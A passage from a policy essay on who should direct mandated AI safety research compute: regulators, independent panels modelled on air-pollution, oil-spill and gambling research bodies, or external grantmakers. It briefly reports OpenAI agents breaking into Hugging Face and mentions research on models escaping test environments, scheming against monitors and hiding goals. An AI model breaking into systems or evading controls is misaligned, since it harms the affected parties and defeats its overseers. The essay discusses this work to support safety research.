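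A safety share that bound every large US developer would avoid this problem domestically, though developers abroad, like the pipelines without a surcharge, would still not have to contribute. The arrangement also suits AI because a regulator that approves plans needs to judge whether a program is aimed at the public's problems, which is easier than judging whether one experiment is better than another. Its weakness is that whoever drafts the plan largely directs the research. If each developer drafted its own plan, the regulator might end up approving slightly improved lists of research for making the developer's next product safer.

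A yearly plan would also be too rigid unless it left some of the compute unassigned. OpenAI announced a change of course less than two weeks after its Astra tests.

### Who could do this for AI

The US candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It is meant to be industry's main contact in government for AI testing and collaborative research, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The bill would authorize CAISI to write standards, but only voluntary ones.

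CAISI is also small for the job. Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. The Institute for Progress wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI and has previously recommended 184 staff, which it regards as a minimum. The top tier of developers in the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier AI, starts at $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. A 5 percent safety share would be about $167 million a year for a company at that threshold. CAISI would be directing research worth about twice its own recommended budget at just one developer, on top of its other duties.

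The UK's AI Security Institute has more of the necessary expertise. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It evaluates frontier models, runs its own research and funds outside work on alignment. It also does enough of its own testing that *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists it with OpenAI and Anthropic among organizations that have reported cybersecurity incidents. But the UK government set it up without statutory powers, so it depends on developers' cooperation and could not make anyone follow a research agenda it wrote.

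Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Fines run up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the office's power to enforce these duties began in August 2026. In 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, many of whom worked on other matters, such as promoting AI in European industry. A demand to reduce a risk might force a developer to do some research, but the Act gives the office no safety share to spend and no general power to set research topics.

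None of the three could direct a large safety share now. The British institute would probably need the least time to learn how, and the European office would probably need the fewest new powers.

Political interference is a more serious objection in CAISI's case. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it to reflect the administration's move away from AI safety and toward rapid growth, as Axios reported. If the institute had been directing a quarter of the leading developers' compute, its research agenda would probably have changed too. The government has also been in open conflict with Anthropic, one of the companies CAISI would direct. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes that the administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced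 models for nearly three weeks in June. An official who wanted to punish a company could do so quietly by ordering it to carry out expensive research.

The usual protections are public reasons for each order and a right to challenge it in court. They work, but they also slowed the EPA down. Program approval makes this trade-off easier. A political appointee can distort a yearly plan, but has to do it in public and in one document, and researchers can continue with the existing plan during any dispute.

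### What the 2026 bills would let government decide

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test its products, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The negotiators were also considering a role for the federal courts in blocking unsafe models. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". The duty could influence what a company studies if the law or a later rule counted research on a known weakness as a reasonable step, but the powers described in the report concern testing and release.

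Those talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in November. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported that their possible priorities for January include safety standards, monitoring and more research. The research priority could mean anything from grants to a mandate. Any bill would also need the signature of the president, who suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, or enough votes to override his veto.

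Anthropic's draft bill would give the government less power. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, but only if the model could foreseeably cause over $1 billion in damage in the near future, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, according to Baker Botts. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Developers could pay their outside evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, CNA reported. Neither account describes a power for officials to tell a developer what to research.

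Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise its draft bill after safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it was still working out whether and how to turn newer ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing, into policy language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Cimino's statement and finds it inadequate. He argues that people treat a circulated bill as what a company is asking for, so leaving out the stronger ideas weakens them.

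The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives, comes closer to directing research. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and license the outside organizations that assess the largest developers. License applicants would have to explain how they would prescribe "corrective action" for any deficiency they found. If one of these organizations found that a developer had no reliable way to detect a model that behaves well only during tests, the corrective action might well be a research project, because no product on the market fixes that problem.

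The bill also partly addresses the worry that official lists of topics go out of date. The under secretary would have to review the framework requirements at least once a year, and revoke an assessor's license if advances in technology made its methods obsolete. Annual review is still slow for AI, but it's much better than waiting for Congress to amend a list in a statute.

Several proposals would let government forbid some research, which is a different power from choosing it. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, as well as its release, if there were an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that recommendations Governor Gavin Newsom released in November include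 a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor. Such a cap could free a lot of compute, but the developer would still decide how to use it.

That leaves Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act in California, with its required percentage for safety. In October, Becker hosted a two-day forum with AI experts on current safety research and its gaps, according to KALW. A list of those gaps would be a natural starting point for a public research agenda if the bill gave someone the authority to use it.

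### Moving resources once a threshold is passed

The Institute for Progress published its own proposal in August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had called for the ability to "pace" automated AI research. Fist and colleagues thought "pace" was vague and proposed a two-step version. Government would first identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would then have incentives to move resources from that research to either wider use of existing AI or work that makes further automation safer. The safety work could improve the models themselves or help society withstand them, for example through better biosecurity.

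Waiting for a threshold means that nobody has to give up compute because of a risk that may never appear, and people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on what to do if it does. But waiting also delays the safety research, whereas the best policies in Gan's model put the most compute into safety at the beginning.

Letting the developer choose where the units go is a bigger problem for anyone who wants more safety research. Suppose a developer with 1,000 units crosses a threshold and moves 100 of them out of automated research. It could use all 100 to serve paying customers and still comply with the proposal. Serving customers brings in revenue and safety research mostly doesn't, so developers would need quite strong incentives to do much safety research.

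CAISI could influence the research through guidelines and contracts. The guidelines would cover, among other things, preferred alignment and security techniques and the right balance between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. They would amount to an advisory research agenda, which the Institute for Progress says companies needn't follow exactly. CAISI could also sign contracts with developers to support priority research, for instance by subsidizing compute for their alignment teams. A contract lets the agency choose a project without proving in court that a company should pay for it. But the agency has to find the money, and a developer can turn down the projects it least wants to do, even though the public may need those most.

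The proposal also makes it hard to check whether resources have moved. It asks developers to publish how they divide their compute between different kinds of research and serving customers, but recommends against requiring this by law. CAISI could learn a good deal by placing staff inside the companies. But without reliable compute figures, a regulator might know that a company had crossed a threshold and still be unable to tell whether its alignment team had received more compute.

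## The case for an independent scientific panel

Scientists on an independent panel could judge safety research proposals on scientific merit, because they would lose nothing if a project embarrassed a company or contradicted an agency. Developers have products to sell, and regulators answer to politicians, who renamed the AI Safety Institute and could change a regulator's purpose just as easily.

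Independence also affects who believes the results. Suppose a developer's researchers test a new model for hidden goals a month before its release and find none. Critics will suspect that the company chose an easy test. If government scientists test the model and find hidden goals, the company may say that officials wanted an excuse to block the release. Both sides would find it harder to dismiss a test that neither had chosen. Safety research should help settle which models are safe enough to release, which is harder when only one side accepts the findings.

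The case for a panel depends on its members being able to recognize a promising proposal, and the evidence on how well peer review predicts results is mixed. But panels on air pollution, oil spills and gambling have already used an industry's money to study the harm that industry may cause, and their experience shows what is needed to keep such a panel independent.

### Two committees at the Health Effects Institute

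In the 1970s, American vehicle makers and the EPA kept disagreeing about the health research behind the agency's pollution rules. In 1980 they launched the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to produce research that both could accept. The EPA and the vehicle industry share the cost of its core program, in principle equally. In *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* (Greenbaum, 2012), the institute's president told Congress that the two must also agree on its board members, none of whom may work for a current sponsor.

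The sponsors' influence mostly ends there. They comment on a five-year research plan, but the board appoints two scientific committees without their approval. *HEI's Research and Review Processes* describes how these committees work. The Research Committee turns a topic in the plan into a public call for proposals. A temporary panel of experts scores the proposals for scientific quality, and the committee then chooses a set that works well as a program. The board reviews the selection process and gives final approval. The committee follows each study through progress reports and site visits, but its involvement ends when the researchers hand in their final report.

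The Review Committee then writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses. Its members had no part in choosing or supervising the study, so they have no reason to defend it. At least two biostatisticians take part in each review, and the institute's contracts let it demand the underlying data. The institute publishes the report and the commentary together, free of charge, whatever the study found.

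An AI safety panel that funded a new method for detecting misaligned models could divide the work in the same way. The scientists who backed the method would be tempted to read a weak result generously. A second group, given the code and test records, could check whether the method worked.

All this checking is slow and fairly expensive. In 1986, when the Health Effects Institute was about six years old, Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *Air Quality Standards* that the institute had started 49 projects and finished four. In the year to June 2025, the institute spent $4.8 million on the studies in its research programs and another $1.5 million on planning, selecting, managing and reviewing them, according to its *HEI Annual Report 2025*. That is about 32 cents for every dollar of research, not counting publication and administration.

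### The Six Cities reanalysis

The institute's best-known project checked other researchers' work. In the Six Cities study, published in 1993, Douglas Dockery of Harvard and his colleagues followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. They found that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. A second study, which used American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults, found a difference of 17 percent. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these results to set new limits on fine particles, which come largely from burning fuel.

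Opponents of the limits demanded the raw data. Other people objected that the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. On his way to testify before Congress, Dockery passed protesters in white lab coats with signs reading "Harvard, release the data!" An industry-backed group had hired them, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012).

In April 1997 Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to reanalyze the data from its Six Cities Study, and the American Cancer Society later added its own study to the request. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) gives an unusually full account of how the institute kept the work independent.

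The board appointed nine experts to oversee the project. It excluded anyone who had worked on the studies, but not people who had opinions about them. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of the research. An advisory board that included people from Mobil and the United Auto Workers commented on the plan. Thirteen teams applied to do the analysis. The experts checked the applicants for close ties to the original researchers, advocacy research on the new limits, and a role in writing the EPA's own review of the science. They chose a team from Canadian universities led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

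The parties then spent several months negotiating access to the data. Under the agreement they signed in March 1998, Krewski's team would work in a secure computing facility, keep the participants' records confidential, and return or destroy its copies at the end. The institute would publish the methods and results in full. The original researchers had to explain their data and could add comments to the final report, but they took no part in the reanalysis.

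Krewski's team first repeated the original calculations. It put the risk of death in the most polluted of the six cities at 1.28 times the risk in the least polluted, compared with 1.26 in the original. For the cancer society's data, it got 1.18 instead of 1.17. The team then tried other statistical models and added factors that the original researchers had left out, such as physical activity and marital status, and still found the link between pollution and deaths.

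Some of the findings were less convenient for the EPA. The link with fine particles weakened when the team accounted for sulfur dioxide, another pollutant, and for similarities between neighboring cities. In the Six Cities data, the link also weakened substantially when the team accounted for the decline in pollution during the study. A body that only wanted to defend the agency would have had little reason to look for these complications.

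The argument continued after publication. The American Lung Association said the research vindicated the EPA, according to Truckinginfo's *New Diesel Research Said to Vindicate EPA*. Glenn Keller, who led the engine makers' association, granted that there was "some connection" and turned to whether particles do much harm at low levels. But he also said he was not familiar with the study, so it can't be credited with persuading him. Fox News' *The EPA's Secret Science*, a skeptical column, pointed out that the reanalysis had used essentially the same methodology as the original.

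Thirteen years later, in August 2013, the House Science Committee's *Committee Investigation into EPA's Secret Science* led to a vote to subpoena the EPA for the data, the committee's first subpoena in 21 years. Physics Today's *Congressional committee subpoenas EPA for pollution study data* (2013) reported that the chairman, Lamar Smith, said he would pass the data to "independent" scientists. Krewski's team, which had no stake in the result, had already spent more than two years working on the data.

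So both sides accepted the panel's work only in part. The reanalysis made it hard to argue that Harvard had miscalculated, but people who objected to the cost of the limits could still do so. An AI panel should expect similarly partial acceptance from a company whose next model it has just called unsafe.

### BP's $500 million

On 24 May 2010, about a month after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, BP promised $500 million over ten years for independent research on the oil spill. This promise led to the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative. According to *From Disaster to Understanding*, a history of the program, it began when BP's chief scientist, Ellen Williams, phoned Rita Colwell, a former director of the National Science Foundation. A central premise was that neither BP nor the governors of the Gulf states would influence which projects got money.

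The first grants went out before there was a board to choose them, because oil was still leaking and scientists who waited for a normal competition would have missed the chance to collect early samples. BP (2010) listed $10 million each for the Northern Gulf Institute, the Florida Institute of Oceanography and the National Institutes of Health, and $5 million each for Louisiana State University and a group of marine scientists in Alabama. These fast-track grants came to $40 million, or 8 percent of the total.

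Control of the rest was in dispute for much of the summer. In June the White House announced that BP would work with the Gulf governors on part of the program, and some researchers feared that the governors would steer the money to universities in their own states. In September BP reached a deal with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a partnership of the five Gulf states. BP and the alliance would each appoint half of a 20-member board of scientists, chaired by Colwell.

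The board made all the funding decisions without BP. But under GoMRI's *Master Research Agreement*, which BP and the alliance signed in March 2011, BP kept the right to approve any change to the program's general research themes. BP and the alliance also jointly approved the content of each call for proposals. A sponsor with these powers can't reject a project, but it can keep a subject out of the program. An AI developer with the same rights could let a panel choose freely among studies of misuse but refuse to add hidden misalignment to the themes.

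Despite BP's powers, the board funded work that was awkward for the company. During the spill, responders used about 1.8 million gallons of chemical dispersant, partly in the hope that microbes would break the oil down faster. In 2015, Sara Kleindienst and colleagues, working in a research group that the board funded, reported that dispersant could suppress some of those microbes. GoMRI's *Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative Master Research Agreement* (2011) helped here because it included a publications policy as an appendix.

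The program as a whole is harder to evaluate. Its researchers published well over a thousand peer-reviewed papers, so the money clearly reached productive scientists. But a count of papers can't show whether the board chose better projects than BP or the governors would have chosen. The board was also slow at first, announcing its first large competitive grants in August 2011, 15 months after BP's promise.

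### Britain's gambling levy

Until 2025, British gambling companies had to contribute to research, prevention and treatment as a condition of their licenses, but they could choose how much to give and which approved recipients to fund. Some gave token amounts. The main recipient, the charity GambleAware, commissioned research with money that companies could cut at any time, and some academics refused to take it. OpenAI's promise of 20 percent had a similar weakness, because OpenAI itself decided what the promise meant.

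The government replaced these donations with a compulsory levy in April 2025. A minister told Parliament that the levy would provide "sufficient and sustainable funding" and pay for independently commissioned research, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 2nd December 2025* (2025). Companies pay 0.1 to 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying out winnings, depending on the type of gambling. Twenty percent of the proceeds goes to research and the rest to treatment and prevention. An online casino that keeps £100 million a year would pay £1.1 million, including £220,000 for research.

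The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, collects the money, but UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, chooses the research, relying on expert reviewers to assess proposals. UKRI has about £20 million a year on average for the program, which runs from 2025 to 2030. UKRI is a public grantmaker, not a panel, and it is more independent of the gambling companies than of the government.

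The largest awards so far came in May 2026, 13 months after the levy began, when UKRI set up a national research network with an evidence center at its core. The University of Glasgow leads the center, with partners at King's College London, Sheffield and Swansea (University of Glasgow, *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*). The rest of the network consists of smaller partnerships, including one at St Andrews that received £150,000 to spend a year preparing a bid for a four-year, £5 million project (University of St Andrews, *Funding awarded for new national research programme on gambling harms*). This lets UKRI see how a team performs before committing much money to it. The university counted nineteen projects under the program.

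UKRI sometimes sets the subject as well. The UK government's *Video games and gambling-related harms* invites proposals on that one topic.

UKRI does not let companies that pay the gambling levy host or receive its grants, but they can still work with researchers if the work is "demonstrably independent". UKRI had to clarify its rules after criticism of an early call for partnerships with industry. The campaigner Will Prochaska welcomed the clarification but thought it still left room for groups with gambling money to steer research, according to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy*.

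A complete ban on working with the companies that fund the research would hinder AI safety research more than gambling research. Researchers can learn a lot about gambling by studying gamblers, without help from a casino, but they can't study an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them use it.

### Which protections each panel had

| Protection | Air pollution | Oil spill | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
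| Money committed in advance | Partly. The EPA makes multiyear grants, but its support varies | Yes, by a ten-year agreement | Yes, by law |
| Sponsors with opposed interests | Yes, a regulator and the companies it regulates | Only BP paid, but the Gulf states appointed half the board | No, only gambling companies pay |
| No sponsor veto over projects | Yes | Yes, but BP could block new themes | Yes |
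| Right to publish | Yes, and the institute itself publishes every result | Yes | Yes, as with other public research grants |
| Separate scientists to judge finished work | Yes | No, journals did this | No, journals do this |

None of the three had every protection in full. The institute's main weakness is its funding. EPA grants for its air pollution program fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributed about $5.3 million. The EPA's total support rose because it more than doubled its separate payments for energy research, but it and industry no longer split the core program's funding almost evenly. The EPA's latest grant is worth $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, which compiles federal spending data. That averages $3 million a year, well below industry's recent contribution.

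A safety share would largely solve this problem, because the law would set each developer's contribution. An endowment would be even safer. The National Academies' *Who We Are* explains that $500 million from the criminal settlements over the same oil spill went toward a 30-year program at the Academies. The companies can't reduce that money if they dislike a study. Compute is harder to protect this way, since chips lose value quickly and the developer usually controls them.

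Sponsors with opposed interests are useful because each side watches for favors to the other. Rival developers would be a poor substitute because, although each might like to see a fault found in a competitor's model, none would want research that led to stricter rules for all of them. Government funding would add some of the missing opposition, but it would also let officials put pressure on the panel. The board's right to appoint scientists without asking its sponsors would then matter even more. Funding bodies without this kind of protection have sometimes given in to their sponsors.

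The gambling levy takes another approach and gives its payers no seats or votes, so there is less need to balance them even though they all have similar interests.

### What an AI panel would need

Members should have no income from developers. This is hard to arrange because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or run a university lab that relies on a developer's money or compute. A panel member who kept $2 million of Anthropic shares after leaving the company would lose $100,000 if one of the panel's projects exposed a fault and the share price fell by 5 percent.

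A ban on anyone who had ever taken developers' money would leave few qualified people. Greenbaum warned Congress against putting the choice of scientists in a "strait jacket" and wanted to exclude only those with a real and current conflict of interest. For AI, that could mean that members sell their shares, give up paid work for developers and stay out of decisions about recent employers. The panel would also have to pay well, because members would be giving up some of the best-paid work in science. And it could follow the Six Cities example by appointing a few known critics of the research it funds.

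Access to unreleased models would need to work rather like access to the Six Cities data. Researchers could run experiments on the developer's computers, under an agreement that protected the model's weights and let them publish their results. The developer could comment on a paper and request the removal of instructions that would help an attacker, but the panel would decide. The institute took 11 months to get from Harvard's request to a signed agreement. Every AI developer bound by the share would have to sign in advance, so that each new project did not start with a negotiation.

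The panel would also have to decide within weeks. The Six Cities reanalysis took more than three years from request to report, about twice the length of the takeoff in Gan's model. Even the institute's ordinary grants depend on about one call for proposals a year. BP's fast-track grants paid out sooner, but only because BP skipped the competition.

A panel could reserve some compute for urgent work. If it directed 250 units, it might award 200 through open calls and hold back 50. A few members on call could assign up to 10 of those units at a time within two weeks, for instance to study a new way for AI models to escape from a test environment. The full panel would review those choices afterward and could replace members who chose badly. This would speed up decisions on a fifth of the compute but subject them to less scrutiny.

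The amount of money involved is another difficulty. BP's program, the largest of the three, spent an average of $50 million a year. Even for the smallest developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, a 5 percent safety share would be more than three times that. To direct the shares of several such companies, the panel would need a permanent staff far larger than a committee of professors who meet a few times a year.

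### Two groups that already exist

The European Union has the closest thing to an official AI panel. On 1 June 2026 it appointed 60 independent experts to advise its AI Office and national authorities on enforcing the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They include José Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (University of Cambridge, *CFI members EU scientific panel*). The Act requires members to be independent of AI developers, so the panel already meets the hardest condition on membership.

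It can also get some information. Members can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a serious risk, and can ask it to demand information from the developer. The office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. But the Act mainly covers models already on the European market, whereas a safety share would often pay for work on models that nobody outside the company has seen.

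The panel has no research money or compute to award, and its members serve two-year terms as advisers. Its nationality rules would also be an obstacle. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, each EU and associated country gets at least one member and no more than three, and at least 80 percent of members must come from those countries. The one-per-country minimum takes up about half of the 60 seats, and at most 12 can go to people from elsewhere, although most frontier developers are American. The EU also took almost a year to appoint members after advertising for them in *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025).

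The International AI Safety Report draws on a wider range of experts. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, who was lead author on the call for a one-third share. More than 100 people worked on the second edition, which came out in February 2026. About 30 governments, including China's, and international bodies such as the UN have nominated advisers, which makes the report hard to dismiss as the view of one company or country. The group has also sped up, publishing two short updates in late 2025 because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report.

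But its job is to summarize research that others have published. It awards no grants, and developers have no duty to show it anything. Its international membership helps people trust the report but would make access harder, because an American developer would be reluctant to open an unreleased model to experts a rival government had chosen. The group could probably draft a good research agenda for a safety share within a few months, since it already tracks gaps in the published evidence. It would have much more trouble choosing between two experiments on a model it has no right to see.

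## The case for external grantmakers

The AI Futures Project has proposed letting a developer meet its safety floor by donating compute to external AI safety nonprofits, but has not specified who would pick them. A developer that picked them itself could favor groups that work on its products or never criticize it. An external grantmaker could instead collect compute from every developer and decide which outside researchers get it.

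A panel could do that too, but its members have to agree on one list, and an idea they think hopeless gets nothing. Several grantmakers can each have their own view of what matters. Suppose an unusual project has a one in five chance of convincing any given funder. With five funders who judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67 percent. More bad projects would get funded as well, but a bad project wastes one grant, while rejecting a good one could hold back a whole line of research.

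AI safety funders disagree somewhat. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list from 2026, describes one backed by the investor Jaan Tallinn, whose priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Another, Macroscopic Ventures, supports work on the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. But the funders are less independent than assumed in the arithmetic. They often support the same groups, and the bulletin estimates that one foundation, Coefficient Giving, will supply more than half the money in 2026.

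Coefficient also shows how fast a grantmaker can be. Twelve days after first discussing a proposed institute with its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for it, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The institute will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. By contrast, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, once ran a competition for grants of up to £200,000 in which more than 150 outside reviewers drew up the shortlist. An expert panel then assessed the shortlisted projects, and 20 won grants, worth at most £4 million in total.

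Private funders aren't always fast, however. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for proposals in late 2024 and announced the winners in December 2025. Coefficient is fast because few people have to agree, but that also means fewer people might catch a mistake.

External funding also makes it easier for researchers to contradict a developer. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient funds (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Coefficient's staff have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, so it could publish a report that embarrassed OpenAI without putting that money at risk. Redwood still needed OpenAI's cooperation to see the evidence.

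OpenAI itself argued for outside research in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million grant. The company wrote that developers have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of inquiry. It wanted outsiders to explore ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working as models improved.

Nobody elected these funders, though. If a law made developers hand compute to private foundations, wealthy donors would direct resources that the public had compelled companies to give up. A legislature could limit the problem by licensing several grantmakers, including at least one public research funder, and requiring each to publish its grants and its reasons for them.

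### How a grantmaker chooses

A grantmaker can name a topic and ask for proposals on it. For the round it announced in 2025, the Frontier Model Forum asked for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. It chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025). In one of them, Apollo Research will build monitors that check AI agents for scheming without access to the agents' internals.

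A call for proposals suits gaps that a funder can already see, but whoever writes the call directs much of the research. In 2026, several funders, including Google DeepMind, asked for research on the risks that arise when millions of AI agents interact. According to Technion's *Schmidt Sciences*, the call drew on three recent papers, the first from Google DeepMind itself.

An open call leaves more of the choice to applicants. UK AISI's Alignment Project published a list of priority areas but considered any research that would help with alignment or control (keeping a model from doing harm even if its goals are wrong). It received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The criteria were relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team.

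Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to improve the proposal with an assigned expert, called a research sponsor. UK AISI's *How to apply* requires the final panel to be independent of these sponsors, much as the Health Effects Institute keeps its two committees separate.

The 60 winners included economists at Yale and MIT who will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Two Stanford researchers will test a training method whose results should be easier to predict. A committee of AI specialists listing topics might not have thought of either.

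Regranting is faster and more personal. A funder gives each trusted individual a budget and lets them make grants on their own judgment. At Manifund, a platform that runs such a program, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes its best-known success, a research group called Timaeus. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was one of four regrantors who gave the group its first $143,000 in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organization to which Coefficient has given $160 million.

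Manifund calculates that if its grant had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than all the regranting it has ever funded. But this figure reflects how much a later funder was willing to pay, not how much the research achieved. Manifund also chose the example in hindsight, for an appeal for donations.

Under a safety share, regranting would also let employees of AI developers fund work on problems they know are urgent inside their companies, without asking a manager to approve the project. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI developers.

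Finally, a grantmaker can back people instead of projects, paying a researcher or a team for several years and letting them change course. Most of the evidence on such grants comes from biomedical science. Coefficient does something similar for organizations. Its staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. According to the bulletin, Coefficient usually finds its grantees through its own research instead of applications, which saves time but makes it harder for an unknown researcher to get noticed.

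### The main funders in late 2026

The newest large funder is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder who leads the foundation's AI resilience team, announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. The program covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety, so only part of the money will go to the kind of research that a safety share is meant to support.

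| Funder | Sums | Who pays | Who selects | Latest round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million; grants of £50,000 to £1 million | The British, Canadian and Australian governments, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, and foundations | UK AISI, with expert reviewers and a moderation board | 60 projects, announced February 2026 |
| AI Safety Fund | Just over $10 million since 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors | The Frontier Model Forum, which runs the fund | 11 projects, over $5 million, December 2025 |
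| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025; on track for over $1 billion in 2026 | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | Its own staff | No fixed rounds; $352 million committed in August 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | About $10 million in 2025 and $20 million in 2026, on the bulletin's estimates | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Schmidt Sciences, guided by its own research agenda | Two calls, closing in May and August 2026 |
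| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million for AI resilience so far | The foundation, from its OpenAI wealth | Its own team | First grants, being finalized in mid-2026 |

Coefficient's totals include training and recruiting people for the field as well as technical research. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $5 million per project in its May call, with decisions due in the summer. Its August call, the joint one on interacting agents, offered awards of up to $1 million, according to University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*.

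Two of the five have become less certain sources of money. In February, UK AISI announced the Alignment Project's first awards and promised a second round in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. The Meridian Institute, which originally ran the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The Forum will spend what is left on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, according to its *AI Safety Fund*.

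A mandated safety share would give grantmakers a steadier supply of money. Without one, much of the growth in their funding may depend on the AI developers' success. Stan reported that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds, but only if OpenAI and Anthropic complete their stock market listings.

### Why compute is not enough

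Even if a grantmaker chose well, donated compute would not let outside researchers do everything a developer's staff can do. Much depends on how closely they can examine the models. For example, a team studying whether AI models hide their real goals could do very different work at each of three levels of access.

| What the team gets | How it could study hidden goals | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
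| Cloud credits, which pay for rented chips | Train small models, or models with public weights, to hide a goal and see which methods detect it | Check whether the results hold for a developer's private models |
| Access to a private model through an interface, by sending requests and reading the answers | Put the model in staged situations and compare how it behaves when it seems to be unobserved | See what happens inside the model or find out what caused the behavior |
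| Weights and training records | Examine the model's internals, retrain it, and look for the data or rewards that taught it to hide a goal | Work freely outside the developer's security rules |

Cloud credits are the easiest to donate and support a lot of good research, including repeating experiments on models of different sizes. Interface access is better for finding out how the newest models behave, including whether they have dangerous capabilities. Its usefulness depends on the terms, such as whether the developer offers only the public version, with safeguards that block the tests, or an unreleased version with the safeguards off.

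Weights are harder to share, because anyone who stole a copy would have the model. A developer would therefore not want to send them to a rented data center, however many credits the researchers had. So the donation rule should also count time on the developer's own computers and let the grantmaker ask for the level of access each project needs.

Some developers have started to allow closer access. OpenAI began a pilot in late 2026 that brings four outside groups into its safety work, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ*. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and Goodfire will examine how models reach decisions. METR will test for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and Transluce will check OpenAI's own safety tests. Under its agreement, Apollo has access only to information relevant to agreed tasks and to certain OpenAI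 employees. METR has had broader access at Anthropic, similar to an employee's.

Employee-level access would let researchers investigate an unexpected result using records that nobody had thought to include in the agreement. It would also expose more of the developer's secrets. A grantmaker could reserve this access for the few projects that need it and require the researchers to pass a security check first.

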